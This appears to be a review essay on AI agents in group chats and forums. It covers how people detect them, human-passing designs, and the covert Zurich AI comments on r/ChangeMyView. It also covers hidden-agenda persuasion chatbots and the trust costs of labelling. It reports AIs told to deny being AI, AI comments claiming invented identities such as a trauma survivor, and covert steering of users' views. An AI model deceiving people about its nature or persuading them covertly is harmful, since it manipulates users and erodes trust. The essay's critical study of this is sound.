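A warning might have helped people spot the AI. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), researchers told everyone beforehand that AI might take part and later asked whether they thought it had. People might also do better with more than ten minutes, though a longer chat would also give them more time to get used to the AI.

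### The cues people used

Participants explained each verdict in a few words. When they called a teammate an AI, they tended to mention speed, repetition or answers that seemed to follow a script. "Fast" was the most distinctive word in these explanations, both when the teammate was an AI and when it was a human.

Some participants apparently took a casual voice as evidence that a teammate was human. When people mistook an AI for a human, the distinctive words in their explanations included "slang" and "emotions". Participants were also less likely to suspect teammates with a conversational style. But in the groups with two humans and one AI, that style was a strong sign of the AI, probably because its instructions had made it chattier than the people.

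A classifier did far better with the same chats, identifying the AI in 95.3% of 149 groups, where guessing would have found it in a third. Yan and colleagues gave it ten features of each teammate's language and timing, and it did just as well without the timing. The AIs used fewer function words, a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone than the humans.

The style matching score counts function words, which people seldom notice. The AIs had picked up features that people do notice, such as typos and lower case, without fully matching the group's use of function words. An AI can evidently pass for a member without scoring especially well on researchers' usual measure of style matching.

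A group couldn't use this classifier as it is, because the researchers trained it on other chats with the same kinds of agent and tested it only on groups with exactly one AI. On a forum, nobody knows how many AIs there are or what instructions they have.

Trust depended more on how a teammate behaved than on whether it was human. The researchers had told some AIs to be supportive and others to be contrarian. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted supportive AIs about as much as humans (averages of 5.57 and 5.47), but trusted contrarian AIs less (4.87). "Disagree" was also among the distinctive words in correct verdicts of "AI", so humans who argue a lot may be mistaken for AIs.

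None of these AIs had a distinct voice, so the experiment doesn't show that people would fail to notice one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy in polished, factual prose. Between 98% and 99% knew afterwards that it was an AI, even in the group that saw no label. The researchers think people probably recognised it by its style. The setting must have helped too, since each person talked to the chatbot alone in an online survey, with no human members to confuse it with.

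### A facilitator that passes for human

Timing is part of an AI's voice. *Humanlike Multi-user Agent (HUMA)* (Jacniacki and Carmona Serrat, 2025) describes a group-chat facilitator designed to get its timing right. Whenever someone posts, reacts or starts typing, HUMA chooses from 20 strategies, such as asking a question, returning to the group's goal or keeping silent.

A language model first scores each strategy from 0 to 1 for how well it suits the moment. The program then adds a variety score, which is k/20 if HUMA last used the strategy k steps ago, capped at 1. If HUMA asked a question five steps ago, asking another scores only 0.25 for variety, so it will probably do something else. Silence always gets the full variety score, so HUMA can stay quiet for any number of steps.

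Before posting a message, HUMA waits about as long as a person would take to type it. At the 50 to 100 words a minute that the designers consider normal, Dinner Bot's casual 16-word message about Lotus Kitchen would take between 10 and 19 seconds. If somebody posts in the meantime, HUMA stops and decides whether to continue, change or drop its unfinished reply.

The designers tested HUMA with 97 people in four-member chats that lasted about ten minutes. In each chat, three participants played a newcomer, an experienced user and a critic in an online community for an AI art program. The fourth member, the community manager, was either another participant or HUMA.

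Participants identified HUMA as an AI 55.4% of the time, but they mistook the human managers for AIs 53.3% of the time. This gives a d′ of about 0.05, where 0 means they could not tell the two apart. They were more confident about the human managers than about HUMA (4.87 against 3.91 on a seven-point scale), although they correctly identified the humans less than half the time. Participants who cited "too perfect grammar" as a sign of AI were as likely to be describing a person as an AI.

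The study is small. The confidence interval for the share of people who would take the human managers for AIs runs from 36% to 70%, which suggests about 30 answers. The human managers were strangers playing a part, with the same written instructions as HUMA, which may have made them sound stilted. The participants were talking about AI art and had to answer "human" or "AI". All of this may have made them more suspicious than the people in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

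Jacniacki and Carmona Serrat give several reasons for making a facilitator seem human. An AI that is almost human can make people uneasy, an effect called the uncanny valley. Instant replies and constant attention can also make a conversation feel unnatural. They think natural behaviour is crucial for keeping users' trust and engagement.

These are good reasons for an AI to slow down and sometimes say nothing, since a bot that answers every message immediately can easily take over a chat. But they don't justify hiding that it is a bot, because a labelled bot like Dinner Bot (AI) could also pause for 15 seconds and give the friends in its chat the same chance to interrupt. The study didn't test a labelled version of HUMA, so it can't show that passing for human increased trust or engagement.

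Jacniacki and Carmona Serrat themselves warn that people could use such agents for manipulation or to fake public support. There is already a commercial market for them. On Product Hunt, a company selling tools for group agents that "must feel human" lists HUMA, "a human-passing group facilitator", as its own research.

### Humans under suspicion

When people can't tell humans from AIs, they suspect some humans of being AIs. In a forum thread with five human strangers and one AI, at the rates in Yan and colleagues' experiment, each human would suspect an average of 1.1 of the other four humans and would have about a 30% chance of suspecting the AI. Only about 22% of their suspicions would be right. Old friends would do much better because they know each other, so this is mainly a problem for forums and large groups.

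People voice the suspicion that they are talking to an AI less often when no researcher is asking. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients of an Indian crisis helpline and its human counsellors. In 1.5% of conversations, clients raised the possibility that they were talking to an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. These figures exclude clients who wondered but didn't ask.

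Clients tended to become suspicious when counsellors didn't answer a question, repeated themselves, sounded impersonal or took a long time to reply. In the group experiment, however, fast replies looked suspicious, so a human can't avoid suspicion just by replying faster or slower. Some of the helpline's clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that opened many conversations.

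Most counsellors assured suspicious clients that they were human, and 55% of those clients became less suspicious. When counsellors changed the subject instead, 52% of clients kept asking, became frustrated or left. This was not an experiment, so the counsellors who answered directly may also have been better at their jobs in other ways. Still, answering directly seems sensible.

But a member's assurance that they are human is only useful if others can believe it. The AIs in Yan and colleagues' experiment had instructions to say "lol, nope, just me here", which is exactly what a human might say. If many AIs do this, humans will lose the easiest way to show that they aren't AIs, which is to say so. A rule that an AI must admit what it is therefore protects the other members as well as the person who asks.

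Being wrongly called an AI can upset people. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), a study of a social platform full of AI accounts, quotes someone who had been called a bot: "It kind of hurt." In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, Jenny Campbell remembers that it first happened to her on Reddit, where she had come across a serious question about mental health.

These accusations are also a poor way to find AI text, according to the headline of a web listing for Miklian and Katsos (2026), *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*. The paper draws on 25 million comments from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News and compares comments that readers accused of being AI with similar comments they didn't accuse.

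Some people probably face more suspicion than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an AI detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. The gap is small, the detector is very old, and the researchers couldn't be sure who was autistic or whether humans wrote every post. They also describe a professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and thought it was because of being autistic. They cite a survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers were twice as likely to say so as white or Latino teenagers.

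If AIs in group chats all use formal, polished paragraphs as their distinct voice, members will learn to associate that style with machines and become more suspicious of people who naturally write that way. A rule that an AI uses its own name instead of "I" would cause much less suspicion of human members, because hardly anyone writes like that.

### How long a label stays in mind

No published experiment seems to have tested how long group members remember that a participant is labelled as an AI, or whether a human-like style makes them forget sooner. The closest studies are of people talking one-on-one with a chatbot.

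In one version of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants saw a label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Afterwards, 97.8% said they had seen the label. Some may have been guessing, since 29.5% of the people shown no label also said they had seen one. If participants who didn't remember the label said yes at that same rate, about 97% did remember it.

That is encouraging, but these chats lasted only two to six turns and the banner stayed visible throughout. The result is only weak evidence about how well a single announcement at the start of a long group chat would work.

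A group also gives people more to remember. Someone alone with a chatbot only has to remember that it is a chatbot, but the five friends have to remember which participant is the AI and, later, which suggestions came from it. They could all know that Dinner Bot is an AI and still forget that it proposed Lotus Kitchen.

Reminders might help with that, but they may do less to prevent attachment. A New York law requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't human. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a Michigan State University researcher whom Higley (2026) interviewed in *Ask the expert*, says there is no clear evidence that such reminders prevent emotional dependence. People who grow close to a chatbot already know what it is, and she worries that reminding them could distress those who have nobody else. She is talking about companion chatbots, though, and a small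 "AI" beside a name is much less intrusive than a message about what the AI cannot feel.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) compared versions of a chatbot that differed in how human-like their design was and how sociably they talked. Users rated the most human-like version as more "humanlike" than the least human-like one, but not as more conscious or intelligent. The difference in "humanlike" ratings was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan.

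People may also know they are talking to an AI and still behave as if they weren't. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), which followed 22 people who talked to a chatbot for a month, argues that users can treat an AI as a human-like companion while knowing that engineers built it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a separate experiment in which 22 participants revealed more to a chatbot that researchers introduced as human, even when they knew it wasn't.

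Both studies are very small, and neither involved a group. But they suggest that researchers would need to ask whether members remember the label and also check whether they tell the AI things they would normally tell only a friend.

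## How an AI that blends in changes a group's decisions

AI participants can change the words a group settles on, the quality of its discussions and sometimes its members' opinions. It is harder to say how much of this depends on people not knowing that an AI is there, because several experiments gave the AI a hidden identity, a human-sounding voice and a definite point of view together. Any of these could have caused the changes.

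### Agreeing on a description

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 24 to describe a tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each group played 40 rounds. In each round, members formed new random pairs, and both partners wrote one English sentence about the figure. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Closer matches earned more money. The figure never changed, so members who kept borrowing their partners' wording could end up with a shared description without discussing one.

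The human players came from universities in China, and the AIs were copies of one model from the Qwen family. Players knew that any of their partners might be an AI, but not how many or which ones were. The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between the members' final sentences.

| AIs among the 24 members | Final agreement | Who moved further towards the other side's first descriptions |
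|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | About 0.75 | The AIs, though this could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | The humans |
| 12 (50%) | About 0.59 | The humans |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | The humans |

Three AIs seem to have helped the humans agree. With eight or twelve, agreement was well below that of the all-human group, because neither side fully adapted to the other. With eighteen it recovered, but the group settled on words like "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical", whereas the group with three AIs had settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit". The researchers think the geometric descriptions are less useful, since a rabbit is easier to remember and for a newcomer to pick up. The humans in the group with eighteen AIs also agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three, even though they had helped to converge on it.

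Chen and colleagues measured how much AIs and humans each contributed to the words a group settled on. They listed the words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds, counted who had used each word in the three rounds after it first came up, and adjusted the counts for the number of AIs and humans. A score of 50% means that the average AI and the average human contributed equally. With eight AIs, the AIs scored 60.7%. The average AI used a word with that score about one and a half times as often as the average human did. The researchers describe this result as a third of the members contributing 60.7% of the final words, which makes it sound larger than it is.

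They sorted the sentences into clusters by meaning, scored ideas in the same way, and then divided the AIs' score for ideas by their score for words. With eight AIs this ratio was 0.599, which implies that the AIs scored only about 36% for ideas. Their words had spread, but the humans still had more influence over how the group interpreted the figure. With twelve AIs the ratio was 1.24, and with eighteen the AIs' score for ideas reached 100%.

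The AIs had two advantages. They were copies of one model, so they began with similar sentences, while the humans' first sentences varied widely. They also changed their sentences less from round to round, so people who were looking for something to agree on kept seeing the same description. When the researchers replaced the eight AIs with a smaller model that couldn't keep its wording consistent, the AIs had much less influence. Agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725, and the ratio of ideas to words fell to 0.462.

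The experiment's main weakness is that it had only enough participants for one group at each share of AIs, so the group with eight AIs may have struggled to agree because of the particular sixteen people in it. Chen and colleagues suggest using a few AIs to help a group agree and a larger share to delay groupthink in brainstorming. Someone should repeat the experiment with many more groups before anyone acts on these suggestions. A chat with five friends and one bot is one-sixth AI, which falls between the share that helped and the share that did the most harm.

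### Adopting wording and keeping it

Chen and colleagues also changed how the AIs behaved, which is the closest their experiment comes to testing the choice of voice. They kept the number of AIs at eight. In one group, they told the AIs to imitate the phrasing and structure of their partners' sentences. In another, they told the AIs to keep their own wording as stable as possible and make only small adjustments.

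| Instruction to the eight AIs | Ratio of influence over ideas to influence over words | Agreement in the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.534 |
| Adopt partners' wording | 0.342 | No clear change |
| Keep your own wording | 1.304 | 9.6% lower |

On this evidence, an AI that picks up the members' words leaves more of the ideas to them, while one that always puts things its own way gains influence over ideas and makes it harder for the group to agree. Supporters of a distinct voice want members to recognise the AI's messages so that they can judge them properly, but a consistent voice might also draw members towards the AI's ideas.

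However, wording and ideas are almost the same thing in this game. An AI that copies "a sitting rabbit" has accepted that the figure is a rabbit. In the friends' chat, Dinner Bot could write in lower case and still propose Lotus Kitchen every week, or write formal sentences and drop the idea as soon as someone mentioned pizza. The instructions changed how readily the AIs gave way, which is separate from capital letters, emoji and message length. Someone who wants Dinner Bot to have less influence could tell it to give way more easily, whatever style it writes in.

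The ratio can fall because the AIs contributed fewer ideas or because they contributed more words, so it doesn't measure influence over ideas by itself.

### Reluctance to copy an AI

After the game, Chen and colleagues showed each participant nine of that participant's exchanges. For each one, the participant guessed whether the partner was a human or an AI and rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Ratings were about 0.46 points lower when participants guessed that the partner was an AI, after controlling for how similar the description was to the participant's own and to what the rest of the group was writing.

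People were also more willing to adopt a description that was close to the group's norm. In a group that is mostly AI, the AIs' descriptions become the norm, so the wish to fit in counteracts people's reluctance to adopt descriptions from partners they take for AIs. In the group with eighteen AIs, the humans were 0.88 points more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AIs, but that group had only six humans.

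Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding which participants are AIs suppresses a reaction that protects people, since members can't be wary of an AI they don't know about. If this is right, it is a good argument for labelling every message, because members need to know a message's source when they decide whether to go along with it.

The experiment supports this view only indirectly. No participant was labelled as human or AI, so the ratings depend on guesses. A participant who disliked a sentence about triangles may have guessed "AI" because of that dislike. Guesses can also be wrong. In Yan and colleagues' three-person chats, people suspected human teammates nearly as often as AI ones, and at that rate they would direct much of their reluctance at humans. With a label, they would at least direct it at the AI. Whether the group would then decide better depends on how good the AI's suggestions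 are.

### Supportive and contrarian teammates

The experiment in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* was closer to ordinary teamwork than a tangram task, which gives people little to argue about. It used the same three tasks and the same casual, undisclosed AIs as Yan and colleagues' detection experiment, but its 905 participants also did their task alone before and after the group chat, which showed whether they had improved.

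Each AI had either a supportive or a contrarian persona. Supportive AIs encouraged people, agreed with them and looked for common ground. Contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and argued against whatever the group was starting to agree on.

The researchers measured psychological safety, which is how safe people feel speaking up, taking risks or making mistakes in a team. Two raters who didn't know which groups contained AIs also scored the quality of each discussion. The table shows the differences from all-human groups in standard deviations.

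| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two people and a supportive AI | No clear change | 0.59 higher |
| Two people and a contrarian AI | 0.67 lower | 0.86 lower |
| One person and two supportive AIs | No clear change | No clear change |
| One person and two contrarian AIs | 0.88 lower | No clear change |

These effects are large for a ten-minute chat. But some of the supportive AI's apparent benefit may not be real, because the raters scored the group's chat, and an AI that writes helpful messages can raise that score without anyone else contributing more.

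Talking with a contrarian AI also helped people in the plane-crash task, which has an expert answer. Those who had talked with one contrarian AI improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. For those who had talked with two supportive AIs, the difference from all-human groups was 0.62. The personas did not reliably affect performance in the other two tasks, or satisfaction with the team in any of the three. A group that wants the right answer might therefore accept an AI that makes the conversation less comfortable.

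Both personas hid that they were AIs and wrote casually, so neither trait can explain why their effects differed so much. The researchers tested whether differences in vocabulary could explain it, using nine features such as positive emotion, politeness and words about conflict. These features explained almost none of the loss of psychological safety, but they may have explained some of the drop in discussion quality, mainly because the contrarian AIs used less positive language. The researchers suspect that subtler things, such as turn-taking and the timing of replies, explain the rest. But both personas followed the same posting schedule, so the simpler explanation is that people felt less safe because a teammate kept disagreeing with them.

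The effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well each participant could tell AIs from humans. They take this as evidence that disclosure alone isn't enough and that designers also need to control an AI's persona. Controlling the persona is sensible, because a label wouldn't stop Dinner Bot from arguing with every suggestion. But the experiment can't show that disclosure alone isn't enough, because no group in the study had a labelled AI. Suspecting that Kevin is an AI is different from seeing "Kevin (AI)" above every message. Members might dismiss criticism from a labelled bot, or they might resent it more.

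### Undisclosed AI on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. They summarised their results in an unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

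There were three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from their posting history. For the third kind, the team trained a model on past comments that had won deltas, so that it would write in the forum's style and follow its unwritten rules.

| Type of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
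|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI trained on the forum's comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies to the original post | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The comparison with the average human is a little unfair. For each post, the AI drafted sixteen replies and another AI chose the best in a knockout tournament, whereas many people on Reddit post the first thing that comes to mind. The forum's experienced debaters are a better comparison, and the personalised AI had a higher success rate than 98% of them. These results cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the team replied to, because it left out posts that were later no longer on the forum. A delta shows only that a reply impressed someone at the time, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.

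The AI trained to sound like the forum did about half as well as the others at persuading people. It ran on a modified version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the others drew on three different models, so the gap may have little to do with style. But the result doesn't suggest that an AI needs to copy a community's style to persuade its members.

According to the researchers, nobody on the forum suggested that AI had written the comments. The members found out in April 2025, when their moderators told them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that people were angry because the forum bans AI-written comments and the researchers hadn't asked its members or moderators for permission. The researchers' accounts had also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others.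 Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but said the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They had read every comment before posting it to check that it wasn't harmful. This review is a weak defence, since some of the comments they approved claimed personal experience of sexual assault. They could also have consulted the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

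The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers later chose not to publish, according to a university spokesperson in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

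Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532 of them. In 42.9%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. In 64.7% it appealed to personal experience, which an AI doesn't have, and in 74.8% it appealed to outside sources such as laws or research. Compared with human replies on the forum, the AI comments were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on experience.

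We don't know whether the comments with invented lives won more deltas, because Jaidka and Ahmed studied only what the comments contained, and the released archive doesn't show which kind of AI wrote which comment. The false identities may have been an important part of the AI's success, or they may have added nothing. The researchers had no right to deceive people in either case.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

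Unlike the Zurich accounts, the chatbot in a later experiment was openly an AI and hid only its aim of changing users' views. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built to work much like ChatGPT. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

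Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. Some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
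| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert argument may have had no effect on support for basic income. One reason is that the chatbot brought it up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. Mentions were rare even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app after five weeks, when few people had come across the subject.

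Rarity only partly explains the small effect. The researchers estimate that the effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who had at least one such conversation because of the chatbot's instructions. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably also increased the open conversation's effect, because participants answered the questions straight after it, while some had last seen a covert argument weeks before.

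An earlier test with the same participants supports this explanation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot and, for some of them, secretly told it to be positive about social media. Those people's attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. The chatbot's aim was hidden in this test too, but the topic was certain to come up and people spent a whole conversation on it.

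On a five-point scale, participants rated the covert chatbot 0.13 points higher than the ordinary one for "trying to persuade" them, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. The open chatbot persuaded them even though they noticed its purpose far more easily.

This may explain why the experiment's results differ from the Zurich results. Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView is asking for counterarguments, so the AI could always write a full-length reply to a willing reader. Its success rate there is weak evidence of what an undisclosed AI could do in a chat where politics rarely comes up. Dinner Bot, for example, may never get a natural chance to mention basic income, but the friends ask it where to eat every week. If a restaurant chain paid to influence its suggestions, the friends would have little reason to resist them, since they had asked for a recommendation.

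Velez and colleagues studied people who were each alone with a chatbot, so their results can't show how an opinion spreads once one member of a group has accepted it. Their participants also knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material.

### Hidden identity, style or numbers

Two further experiments help separate the possible causes. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, 221 students spent four days in nine online discussion threads. Some threads were all human, some included generic AIs, and some included AIs with personas modelled on real Reddit users. In the all-human threads, 63% of participants got no reply, compared with 27% in threads with generic AIs and 21% in threads with personas. The students' own contributions were also more varied when AIs took part. Their average similarity was 0.40 without AI and 0.30 to 0.31 with either kind.

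The personas shared personal experiences more often, while the generic AIs asked more questions. This made little difference to the outcomes, so the human-like manner doesn't seem to have been what helped. The students were probably responding mainly to getting a reply. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot led people to raise a wider range of arguments even when they knew it was an AI. Anyone who wants an AI to enliven a quiet forum can therefore label it as an AI and not give it an invented personal history.

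| Experiment | What participants knew | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a shape | Any partner might be an AI | Number of AIs, their consistency and how readily they adopted wording |
| Three-person teams | Nothing about AI until afterwards | Supportive or contrarian persona, and number of AIs |
| r/ChangeMyView | Nothing about AI until afterwards | Use of personal details, and training on the forum's comments |
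| Student discussions | AI might take part | No AI, generic AI or AI with a persona |
| Basic income chatbot | They were talking to an AI, but not what it would argue | Covert or open argument |

None of these experiments gave people the same messages with and without an AI label, so we don't know how much hiding its identity adds to an AI's influence. An AI can be influential without hiding its identity, since the open conversation about basic income changed a lot of minds. The best evidence that hiding it adds something is the reluctance that Chen and colleagues found, but this evidence rests on guesses made after the game.

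The case that an AI's style affects a group's decisions is even weaker. The AI trained on the forum's comments persuaded fewer people than the AIs without that training, and the student discussions improved about as much with plain AIs as with human-like ones. An AI's position and how long it can argue for it seem to matter more than whether it sounds like a member. Matching the group's style might still increase an AI's influence indirectly, by helping an undisclosed AI avoid suspicion or by making members forget that a participant is labelled as an AI.

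Consistency has the most direct support, since the AIs in the description game gained influence over ideas when they stuck to their wording and lost it when they gave way. The evidence on the number of AIs is less clear. More AIs meant more influence in that game, but there was only one group for each number of AIs. In the three-person teams, a second contrarian AI did not clearly do more harm than the first.

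The number of AIs in a group chat could matter more as people bring their own agents. Suppose Dan, Priya and a third friend each ask an agent where the group should eat, and all three agents run on the same model. The agents may well suggest the same place in similar words, as the copies in the description game did from the first round. With accurate labels, the friends would know that three AIs had replied and on whose behalf, but they might still count three recommendations for Lotus Kitchen when there was really only one. To prevent that, the labels would also have to name the model.

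## What disclosure costs in trust and usefulness

People may trust an AI less, and get less use out of it, once it is labelled as an AI. This is the main practical argument against labelling, and the most striking evidence for it comes from sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%, and customers thought the bot knew less and had less empathy.

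Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, as did customers' experience with AI. But late disclosure works by letting people talk for a while under a false impression, and EU law now requires disclosure by the first interaction.

In experiments, people also consistently cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones, according to *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026). Researchers call this gap the machine penalty.

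A sales call is a poor model for a chat among friends, though. The customers hadn't asked for the call, and some may have welcomed an excuse to end it. More recent results are mixed, partly because researchers have measured different losses. Labelling the AI can lower trust in it or in the person who brought it into the conversation. Hiding the AI also lowers trust if somebody finds out.

### Trust in the AI

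The best recent evidence of a penalty in groups comes from *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026). In this study, 2,234 people in the United States played a bargaining game in groups of three. In each round, the players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, and a split became final once they had held it for ten seconds. Each group played ten rounds, and one round, chosen at random, determined everyone's bonus.

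Every player was human, but some were labelled as AI on their opponents' screens. Players could not see their own label, so any difference in earnings had to come from how the others treated them.

| In groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
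| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than players labelled as human. Most of the gap (71%) came from worse terms rather than from exclusion from deals, and it remained even when all three players had agreed to the deal. The gap was already present in the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, they offered an average of 3.33 points to the one labelled as human and 2.39 to the one labelled as AI.

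The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labelled human as when only one was, which is discouraging for a chat with five friends and one bot. The gap also showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds, as it might have if people had just needed time to get used to playing with an AI.

However, players may have given an AI fewer points because they thought a machine had no use for money. We can't infer much from that about whether they would take restaurant advice from Dinner Bot, which doesn't get a share of anything.

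Mutzner and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the bargaining study, found no penalty in a different game. Three people and a computer-controlled player each received 100 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.625. Some groups believed the fourth player was human and others believed it was an AI. Depending on the group, the computer-controlled player gave everything, gave nothing or matched the previous round's average contribution.

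Among the 236 participants, the label made no detectable difference to contributions, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 5 tokens out of 100. The label also made no difference in a one-on-one game afterwards, in which people chose whether to cooperate with a member of their group.

Mutzner and colleagues think the label had no effect because players saw only the group's total, not each player's contribution. Another likely reason is that anyone who held back tokens to spite the AI would also have hurt two other people. In the bargaining game, a player could give the AI a bad deal and keep the points. A group chat partly resembles both games. Everyone can see which messages came from Dinner Bot, but the friends all benefit if it finds a good table, so they have little to gain by ignoring it.

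A labelled AI can also remain persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read messages about public policies. Some readers were told that an AI had written the message, others that a human had, and the rest were told nothing. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

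Other studies have found different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another experiment, people rated the source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

That last result suggests that ratings of trust can fall without any change in what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar finding. Participants discussed a real personal dilemma over eight turns with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A plain AI label did not detectably change their opinion of it. People alone with a chatbot usually know it is an AI, so they may have learned nothing new from the label. A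 label that warned of the flattery lowered their moral trust in the AI by 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

This suggests that a label won't make an AI useless, but also that it won't protect people from poor advice. If the friends follow a labelled Dinner Bot as readily as an unlabelled one, they will also follow it when it recommends a restaurant that has closed. However, Chen and colleagues' participants said they were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took for an AI, so labels may affect wording more than opinions.

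Losing some trust isn't always harmful. When Priya recommends a restaurant, the others know that she has eaten there and will have to face them if it's awful, whereas Dinner Bot has only read about it. The AI label is useful if it makes the friends check the reviews before they book. Researchers who report a fall in trust should also say whether the AI deserved the trust it lost, but these studies mostly can't show that. The bargaining experiment is an exception because the "AI" players were people making decisions under the same rules as everyone else, so nothing about them justified the discount they suffered.

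### Trust in the person who brought it

When a member brings an AI into a group, the others may think less of that member. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. In each experiment, some participants learned that a person or firm had used AI for a piece of work, and they trusted that person or firm less.

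| Who disclosed using AI | Whose trust fell | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. It also fell among participants who knew AI well and used it often. The journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not people already knew about the AI.

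The same two researchers have since found the effect again. For *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less, with an average score of 2.38 against 2.81 for the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. A further experiment with the same design produced the same pattern. These are useful checks, but a replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

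Schilke and Reimann think disclosure makes a person's way of working seem unusual, which leads others to doubt the person's commitment and sincerity. Their data fit this account, but they measured these three impressions without varying them separately, so they can't be sure that one leads to another.

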